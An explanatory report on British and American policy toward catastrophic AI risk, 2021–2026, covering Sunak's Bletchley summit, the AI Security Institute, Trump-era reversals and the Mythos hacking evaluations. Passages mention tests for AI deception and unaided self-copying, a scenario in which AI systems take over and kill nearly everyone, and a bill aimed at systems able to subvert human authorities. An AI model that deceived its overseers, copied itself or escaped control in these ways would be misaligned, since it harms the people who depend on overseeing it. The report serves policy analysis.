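On 29 March 2023, British ministers presented Parliament with a white paper, a formal statement of government plans. They proposed to regulate AI with a light touch and mentioned existential risk in a box about risk assessment. Less than seven months later, in a speech at the Royal Society, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak read out the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI and announced a government institute to test AI models.

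Sunak's change of mind is better documented than Biden's because he explained his reasoning himself, at length and on the record. It was also smaller than it looks, since the British government had acknowledged the risk in writing before he became prime minister.

### The 2021 strategy and the 2023 white paper

The UK government published its *National AI Strategy* in September 2021, when Boris Johnson was prime minister and Sunak was chancellor. Near the end, the strategy said the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across most mental tasks, and "non-aligned" means its goals differ from those its makers intended. In the last two of its ten actions on governing AI, the government promised to coordinate work across departments on assessing long-term risks,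 and to study with defence officials and researchers how to prevent catastrophic ones.

This went much further than the Obama White House had in 2016, when its science council concluded that such concerns should have little effect on current policy. But Britain committed only to assessing and understanding the risk, and it provided no dedicated budget.

The white paper on regulation that the strategy had promised for early 2022 arrived more than a year late. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. The government planned no new regulator and, at first, no new law, though ministers expected to require regulators later to take the principles into account. Donelan argued that legislating too early would burden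 businesses, and that Britain was free to choose its own approach after leaving the European Union.

The white paper illustrates the risks of AI with six invented examples, including a biased loan program, deepfake pornography and a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity. None of them involves an AI system escaping human control. Existential risk from AGI appears much later in the paper, as an example of a "high impact but low probability" risk that a central team would monitor because no single regulator was responsible for it. A Cambridge researcher quoted by the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) called this encouraging.

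The plan for a central team was sensible, because the rest of the framework regulated uses of AI and was a poor fit for this danger. A medical regulator can check an AI system that reads scans, but no regulator's field covers a system that deceives its developer before deployment. Ministers also wrote that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk, which is reasonable when the risk is a biased loan program but not when the harm would be irreversible.

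### Did Sunak ever dismiss the risk?

Before May 2023, Sunak talked about AI mainly as a source of growth. The technology news site UKTN (2023) noted that he had previously outlined a vision to accelerate Britain's AI sector. This is evidence that existential risk from AI was a low priority for him, but he is not known to have ridiculed or dismissed it, so he counts as silent on the scale of public positions.

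His government is harder to place on the scale. It had named the risk twice but shown no sign of alarm. The scale doesn't measure how much a speaker intends to do about a risk, and between March and November 2023 the British government changed its priorities far more than its view of whether the danger was real.

### From the white paper to the Royal Society

Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, published the essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" in the *Financial Times* in April 2023. That month the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, and in June Sunak appointed Hogarth to chair it. Matt Clifford, who ran a start-up investment company and chaired a government research agency, helped set up the taskforce and later became one of Sunak's two representatives in preparing the summit.

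People often credit Hogarth and Clifford with persuading the prime minister. The timing is consistent with this, since Hogarth's essay appeared about six weeks before Sunak first met the heads of the leading laboratories as a group. But Sunak may have appointed them because he was already worried. Clifford emphasized misuse, and told a television interviewer that June that AI models two years away could pose threats that killed many humans, though not all.

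Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on 24 May, according to Inquirer Technology's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits*. Their joint statement, which the UK government published as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed the risks they had discussed, "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Officials had published the word "existential" six days before the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction. The joint statement also defended the white paper's approach, and it doesn't record who raised existential threats or what Sunak thought of them.

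The readout also shows that the taskforce originally had aims beyond safety. Sunak spoke of advancing Britain's AI capability and improving public services, and the company heads agreed to work with the taskforce on these goals. The next sentence of the readout covered its safety work. By October, the taskforce's purpose had shifted towards safety, and Sunak was describing the same £100 million as more funding for AI safety than any other country had provided.

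In June, during a visit to Washington, Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, urged him to go further. It proposed that the taskforce report directly to the prime minister and that Britain create a national laboratory, called Sentinel, to research and test safe AI. In September ministers told Parliament, in the *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), that the summit would take place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War.

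Sunak gave his fullest account of the danger on 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that criminals could use it for cyberattacks and fraud. He also said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, and he quoted the statement on extinction in full. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this now, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

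He gave two reasons for acting anyway. The consequences would be incredibly serious if the unlikely thing happened, and leaders had a responsibility to take the warning seriously because many of the biggest developers were themselves giving it. The second reason is the best evidence of what moved him, because he gave it in public and it fits the dates. He was appealing to the authority of people who knew the technology, and didn't mention a demonstration or an accident. It is reasonable for a non-expert to rely on such people, though they were also selling the technology.

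In the speech, Sunak expressed concern about extinction, the top step of the scale, though he gave it a low probability. That counts as a shift, but a weak one on the first test, because he had previously said nothing about the risk rather than arguing against it.

Sunak then said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write laws that made sense for something they didn't yet fully understand, and proposed that the government learn to test models itself. Four days later Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made companies report to the government. Sunak had required nothing of them, even though he had talked about extinction and Biden's order never mentioned it.

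### Other explanations for the change

Many critics thought Sunak wanted a role for Britain after Brexit, and the public record gave them support. The May readout described Britain as well placed to lead the international discussion. In June he said he wanted the country to be the home of global AI safety regulation, and in October he said that leading on safe AI would attract jobs and investment. This motive explains why he hosted a summit better than it explains why he chose this subject, since a prime minister who only wanted investors could have held a summit on AI and growth and left extinction out. He probably wanted both the role and the safety, and the two aims didn't conflict until somebody proposed a law.

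Some also suspected that Sunak had grown too close to the AI companies. He relied on them for voluntary access to their models, interviewed Elon Musk on stage after the summit, and in 2025, after leaving office, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. The later jobs are poor evidence of what he believed in 2023. He also told the Royal Society that companies shouldn't be "marking their own homework", and he hired people to check their work. Closeness to the companies explains his preference for voluntary measures better than it explains his concern about the risk. But he had also inherited that preference. The *National AI Strategy* records that in 2018 the government agreed with the House of Lords that blanket AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate at that stage.

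In Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, experts also objected that Sunak was still too focused on speculative catastrophes and not enough on the harm AI was already doing. But most of the dangers he listed in the speech were ordinary ones, such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and he wanted the new institute to examine bias and misinformation as well. The critics turned out to have a point about the institute, because a later government told it to leave bias alone.

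### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria. Sunak had insisted on inviting China despite some opposition, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

The governments declared that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They traced the danger to both intentional misuse and problems of control, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They expressed concern about loss of control but didn't use the word "extinction". It is remarkable that the United States and China both accepted such a text, but diplomats choose wording that every party can accept, so the declaration is weak evidence of what any one government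 believed.

The declaration committed its signatories to identify risks together and to keep meeting, but it was not legally binding. On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. Sunak had also proposed an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and its work grew into the *International AI Safety Report*.

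### What UK AISI could and couldn't do

The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023, with Hogarth as chair. In their later response to the consultation on the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, ministers described it as the first government-backed organisation of its kind in the world. The United States announced its own institute the same week.

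UK AISI examines models for dangerous abilities, does safety research and advises ministers. It isn't a regulator, and it can't demand access to a model, block a release or fine anyone. Sunak could announce it in October and have it running in November because creating it didn't require an Act of Parliament.

At first the arrangement suited both the companies, which got free testing by people with security clearances, and the government, which learned things it couldn't have learned from published papers. But access depended on goodwill, and in 2026 the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining American frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. By 12 October UK AISI had resumed its tests, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British law requiring access might not have prevented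 the interruption, since the developers are American and would probably have put a direct order from Washington first.

### UK AISI under Labour

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and kept UK AISI. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

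The institute still tested for loss of control, although its new name suggested a retreat from that risk to misuse. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, a minister told the House of Lords in February 2026 that the institute was testing frontier models against red lines that included deception and the ability to copy themselves without help. It had run more than 30 such tests in about two months. The institute also tested Mythos that spring.

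Labour was much slower to legislate. Before the election it had promised to bind the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for new laws, repeated the aim, but no bill followed. Asked in January 2026 about future legislation, the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan wouldn't speculate. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) wrote that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". This restated Donelan's 2023 approach and had the same gap.

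Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 without a general election. When peers asked about AI legislation that month, the minister pointed to UK AISI and a bill on regulation for growth (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one, and for a single regulator. The committee based its call on human rights rather than extinction; Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes its concern as the "scale and seriousness" of the threats to those rights.

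Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, went further that month with a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk, drafted it. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. Defining it by outcome avoids arguments about how intelligent a system must be, but a regulator would have to recognise such a system before anyone finished building it. The bill would therefore also restrict "precursors", the resources that could go into making one. The government said that a ban wasn't the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Bills from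 individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

### Burnham's turn in the autumn of 2026

The narrower measures came in October, when Narayan, who by then attended cabinet as minister for AI, promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. They would cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they are meant to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks. If Parliament passes them, they would be the first British law written with that danger in mind. In the speech announcing the plans, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", which leaves open whether legislation will ever be necessary.

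The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies how AI affects society, objected that the plans included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). A few days before the speech, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

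In November a committee of MPs identified ten gaps in Britain's defences. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised UK AISI's work as invaluable, but warned that voluntary cooperation couldn't guarantee access to a model before its release, or action when officials and a company disagreed about its safety. The committee wanted the government to have legal powers, which Sunak had chosen to do without, to inspect models and to restrict or halt their deployment.

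Burnham came to the subject late. According to the law firm TLT (2026), his government's AI priorities in his first weeks were chip manufacturing and drones, which he framed as part of a plan to "reindustrialise" Britain. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a point where it could improve itself with little or no human direction, in ways that people might be unable to control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) attributes this view to his conversations with UK AISI and the heads of AI laboratories. He had just spoken to Amodei and Hassabis, two of the three men who met Sunak in May 2023.

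Burnham also asked UK AISI to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the danger. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the institute called itself "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. The most important long-term effect of Sunak's decision may be that it created a body inside the government whose staff could tell a later prime minister, from another party and with other priorities, that the risk was real.

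A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had also just forced some public services offline. Burnham told MPs that its speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI, though investigators hadn't established who was responsible. The writer Tom Ough, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought that Burnham became "truly exercised" about AI only after the attack and the letter. But the letter warned of loss of control, which is a different risk from people misusing AI to carry out attacks. Burnham's change also seems to have been less sudden than this suggests, since Narayan had said on 12 October that Burnham was making AI a central focus of Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027.

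Burnham's public position moved from near silence to concern about loss of control, though his quoted words don't mention extinction. He created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for G20 leaders to agree in November 2027. The compact would keep humans able to intervene, make developers report incidents and let independent experts check their work. He conceded that waiting until the summit would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that his government still planned to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home. Until Parliament passes such a law, a developer can refuse to show UK AISI its next model.

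## January 2025 to March 2026: the Trump administration dismisses the warnings

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, in an order that cancelled 78 of Joe Biden's orders and memoranda. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal the AI order, calling it dangerous because it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The platform didn't discuss whether AI could end humanity.

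Four officials explained the new approach over the following year: Vice President JD Vance; David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency; Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Their statements are the baseline for judging who changed course in 2026. Vance and Sacks attacked people who worried about safety, Kratsios rejected international control of AI, and Lutnick gave the government's testing institute a new purpose. None of them publicly argued that AI couldn't cause extinction.

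### Vance in Paris

Vance spoke on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the meeting Rishi Sunak had hosted at Bletchley Park. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he said, according to Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025), explaining that he had come to talk about opportunity. He later said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by countries that build power plants and chip factories.

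The speech counts as dismissal on the scale of public positions because Vance gave reasons to set safety concerns aside. He never said which dangers people were wringing their hands about, though, and much of the speech attacked European regulation. Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) presented the speech as a rebuke to Europe.

Vance ended by describing a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, which he had held the day before. He said such weapons were dangerous in the wrong hands but incredible tools for liberty in the right ones. He then conceded that worries about AI safety did not all "go out the window", but insisted that "focus matters". The comparison allows for misuse, since anyone can steal a sabre, but not for loss of control, because a sabre can't act on its own.

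The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's non-binding pledge, which more than 60 countries backed, according to Tech Brew's *Lighter regulation was in vogue at the Paris AI Summit* (2025). The pledge called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI, so the refusals are weak evidence of either government's view of extinction risk. Washington was not alone in losing interest in safety. EU leaders at the summit also made competition their main focus, according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025).

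### What Vance said in Rome

Three months later Vance sounded much more worried in an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, held in Rome after the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV and released on 21 May 2025 (Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025)). The blogger thezvi reproduced long passages on AI from the interview in *AI #117*.

Vance doubted that AI would destroy jobs on a large scale, pointing out that there were more bank tellers than when the cash machine arrived. He worried about "pretty much everything noneconomic", including teenagers coming to prefer chatbots to people. He also said, "We could wake up very soon in a world where there is no cybersecurity." In that world, he said, bank accounts would no longer be safe, and communications systems would be hostile or would not work.

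Vance had also read the work of one of Douthat's earlier guests, which thezvi identified as *AI 2027*, a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues. In it, AI systems take over AI research, and in one of the two endings they kill nearly everyone. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if China didn't pause too, "we find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

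thezvi called the argument about jobs a zombie, since AI might also take the new jobs that displaced workers moved into. But he thought the answer about a pause was much better than he would have expected, and treated it as an opening bid: Vance might accept a pause if it were necessary and China joined in. Vance may also have brought up China to get past an awkward question. Either way, he took the question seriously enough to think about what a pause would cost.

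In Rome, Vance expressed concern about misuse of AI and came close to expressing concern about loss of control. He described the danger of AI-assisted hacking on the record eleven months before the spring of 2026, which complicates any account in which he discovered it that spring.

### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks wrote on X on 9 August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong," according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). In some of those narratives, one AI model pulled so far ahead that it dominated the others. Sacks pointed out that five American companies were instead competing hard at the frontier, but conceded that this could change.

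The companies were competing closely, which is evidence against scenarios in which the first company past some threshold leaves everyone else behind. It is much weaker evidence against the general argument for existential risk, because none of Carlsmith's six premises requires a single winner, and close competition gives each company a reason to release a system before understanding it.

In November Sacks criticized the people giving the warnings, blaming American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion of spending on existential risk to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do the most good they can. The donors included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted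 founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. As evidence that this spending had worked, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, replied that AI had enormous potential and also posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that wealthy people's support for a claim is no argument against it, and that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the dangers the billionaires talk about. If he is right about the public's worries, the donors' billion dollars did little to spread their own concerns. The polling is also weak evidence for Sacks's claim, because China and America differ in too many ways for it to isolate the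 effect of philanthropy.

Sacks's November post was ridicule in the sense used here, because he treated the people giving the warnings as a paid campaign. His attacks continued in January 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported his warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race.

### Kratsios at the United Nations

Kratsios ran the office that John Holdren had led when he played down superintelligence in 2016, and that Arati Prabhakar had led when she took ChatGPT to Biden. On 24 September 2025 he addressed the UN Security Council for less than five minutes, according to the Lexington Institute's admiring account, *Kratsios On AI*. He said the United States would "totally reject" any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally or govern it worldwide. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* quotes his statement and accuses him of trashing an idea that was already far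 from becoming reality.

Nobody had offered the UN that kind of control. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reported that officials and industry figures had asked for more international scrutiny of AI. The UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance the next day, and CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes it as a platform for annual discussions. Kratsios could answer that discussion forums sometimes become regulators.

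Kratsios used nearly the same words at a summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, according to AFP (2026). That morning the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had said that a new expert panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality". Kratsios therefore had an occasion to discuss loss of control, but he talked about bureaucracy instead. This report counts him as silent on the risk, because someone can object to the UN as a regulator while holding any view about extinction.

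### The case for setting the warnings aside

Those who dismissed the warnings had a better case than the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" suggests. In 2025 nobody could point to an AI system that had escaped human control and done catastrophic damage, and rules written for a hypothetical system may not suit the real one. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a favourable review of the Paris speech, praised his preference for "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may build a technology until somebody shows that it does harm. This works well for products like cars, because a manufacturer can recall a model with bad brakes, but not if the first harm to be clearly proven is irreversible. Vance was also speculating when he predicted an industrial revolution comparable to the steam engine.

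He also argued that regulation helps the largest companies. Lawyers and paperwork cost a small company a larger share of its income, and Vance said that some smaller firms had simply blocked European users to avoid the EU's privacy rules. He said that when a "massive incumbent" asked for safety regulation, governments should ask whom it would benefit. That is a good question, but it was a weak objection to Biden's reporting duty, which only a few very rich companies could trigger with a general-purpose model. Some of the industry's richest people also opposed strict rules. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to fight them.

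The argument about China is the hardest to answer. If America pauses and China doesn't, America may face the same dangerous technology in the hands of a rival. But this is only an argument against a unilateral pause. A company can report a training run, or let the government test a model, without giving up much of its lead. It also matters less who builds a system if nobody can control it.

Vance's last argument was that governments and large companies might use AI to control what people think. He recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black, and promised that American AI would never become a tool of "authoritarian censorship". Governments already censor people, and an official with the power to declare a model unsafe could abuse that power to suppress opinions. But Google made the best-known of those image generators, and Biden's reporting duty had nothing to do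 with models' political views. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". The order may be a fair demand from a customer, but it also uses government money to influence what AI says.

### What the dismissal changed

Trump signed a replacement order on 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's. It made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy, required agencies to undo anything done under Biden's order that conflicted with that goal, and gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Companies no longer had to report their largest training runs or their safety test results to the government.

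Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators (US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025)). In a speech that evening, he described CAISI as a place where people would "voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards" (Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025)).

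Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to defend American companies against burdensome foreign rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). His three examples are all forms of misuse. He didn't mention loss of control, though Biden's October 2024 memorandum had asked the institute for tests relevant to it. Carvao (2025) found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because he promised both to uphold national security standards and to stop them from limiting innovators.

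The administration also made it easier to sell advanced chips abroad. In May the Commerce Department rescinded Biden-era restrictions on exporting AI chips, as ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* noted. In November the department let G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, saying this would promote American dominance in AI. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than China could previously buy, to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the revenue.

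The China decision is hard to reconcile with the fear of losing to China. In Paris Vance had promised to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". Sacks answered that Chinese companies that depended on American chips would buy fewer from Huawei, China's leading chip designer. That might be true in the long run, but in the meantime China would have more computing power for training AI.

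Trump had less success against the states. Republicans in Congress tried to ban state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1 in July 2025. In September California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and to report serious incidents. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state laws of this kind. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the order's effect depended on the courts and on how much states wanted the money. New York's governor signed a law similar to California's later that month.

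### What survived

The safety institute, renamed CAISI, stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology and kept testing models, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), although Washington AI Network had reported that Trump was closing it. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left in February 2025. The testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024 remained in use. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI's staff had found two unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent that would have let an attacker take control of the computer it operates for its user.

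The action plan that Sacks, Kratsios and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, signed in July 2025 also took AI's dangers more seriously than they did in their speeches. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026), the plan opposed letting international bodies create frameworks for governing AI. But it also told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and it called for research into how to understand and control AI systems. It said their inner workings were "poorly understood", which made them hard to predict and therefore hard to use where lives were at stake. A researcher worried about loss of control could have written much of that passage, but the plan presented the problem as one of military reliability and didn't mention extinction.

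### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had supported California's law, and in October 2025 Sacks accused the company of "fear-mongering" to get rules that suited it. By 21 October, a Fortune headline referred to a "clash with Trump administration".

The most damaging dispute was over how the military could use AI. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In early 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said that it had no intention of breaking the law, and that a supplier should not dictate to the armed forces. That position has some merit, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Anthropic argued that the law had not caught up with what AI made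 possible, and that its models were not reliable enough to choose targets without a human.

Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used for his reporting order. He also threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that one threat treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger.

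On 27 February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and made it formal in early March. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the measures, ruling that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another statute while that case continued.

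Officials now had strong reasons to avoid Anthropic, one of the companies that talked most about extinction, though neither side had raised the subject in their dispute. When Anthropic showed officials in April what Mythos could do to computer networks, those who wanted its help had to deal with a supplier the president had told the government to drop.

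## Spring 2026: which Trump officials changed course after Mythos, and why

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, less than six weeks after Trump had told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Ten days later, Dario Amodei discussed the model at the White House with the president's chief of staff and the treasury secretary. In early May, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described the administration's shift from sneering at AI safety to something that "resembles a mild panic". The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Some officials were certainly alarmed, but almost everything they said that spring, in public or through unnamed colleagues, was about hackers and banks.

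### What Mythos could do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. As late as 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the institute's results from two kinds of test. In the first, a model must break into a target system and retrieve something hidden there. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, which no model could complete before April 2025.

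The second test is closer to a real attack, which takes many steps in the right order. The institute simulated a company network that takes 32 steps to take over completely, and estimated that people would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

The three complete runs raise that average considerably. Excluding them, the seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. The new development was that Mythos sometimes completed every step, which matters because an attacker who can try ten times needs only one success.

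The simulated network was an easy target in some ways, because it had no human defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access to the network, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos also failed to finish a second simulation, of a network with industrial equipment. In later tests by the AI Security Institute, a newer version of Mythos finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first in 3 of 10, so Anthropic was soon no longer the only company with a model that could do this.

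Testers had told Mythos to attack and given it network access. The results are therefore evidence about misuse, and show little about whether the model would attack anyone against its developer's wishes.

Anthropic decided not to release Mythos to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 companies and organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before criminals found them. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that some experts wondered whether the secrecy was a marketing ploy. UK AISI's results are good evidence against that suspicion, because the institute ran its own tests.

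Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told a conference in mid-April that Mythos was not a "special model", Boak and O'Brien reported. He expected other companies to have similar systems within months, and Chinese developers to release models with these abilities for anyone to download free a year to a year and a half later. If he was right, the limited release gave defenders some time but didn't remove the danger. The federal government didn't use that time very well at first. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* reported that the country's leading cyber defence agency still had no access to the model about a month after the White House published its plan for light regulation.

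### The meetings of April

Senior officials may have been worried before the public had heard of Mythos. JD Vance and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, questioned the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft about cyberattacks a week before the announcement, according to a CNBC report in awesomecapital's *Axios* (2026), a blog post and so a second-hand source for this important date. *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a *Wall Street Journal* report by Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews (2026), describes what may be the same call, but dates it only to April. It also lists Elon Musk, Marco Rubio and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as participants, and attributes Vance's concern partly to an earlier White House briefing. If there was only one call, a private briefing helped to worry Vance before the public announcement.

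In the week of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of the largest American banks to discuss what Mythos could do to the financial system. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that banks had warned that advanced models might leave critical infrastructure open to attack, including the Federal Reserve systems banks use to send each other money.

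The best known of these systems is Fedwire. In the first three months of 2026, banks used it for more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion, or about $4.6 trillion each working day. The Treasury also uses it to move its own money. Private alternatives exist, but they couldn't handle all the transfers. If attackers took Fedwire offline for even a few days, companies with plenty of money might be unable to pay their staff.

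Bank executives had raised this problem for years and had been working with the Treasury and the Federal Reserve on ways to move money during an outage. Mythos made the problem more urgent. The banks had also been warning that giving other kinds of companies access to the payment systems would add to the risk. They had a commercial interest in saying so, because some of those companies compete with them, but that doesn't make the warning false. Bessent could check it against the results of tests that neither the banks nor Anthropic had run.

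On 17 April Bessent joined Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, for a meeting with Amodei. According to unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop*, the meeting took place because officials feared that hackers would use tools like Mythos to break into the financial system, and because several agencies, including the Treasury, wanted the model for their own defences. A Trump adviser also complained of "all this drama" and said Wiles had to hear Amodei out and judge how much of what he said was true.

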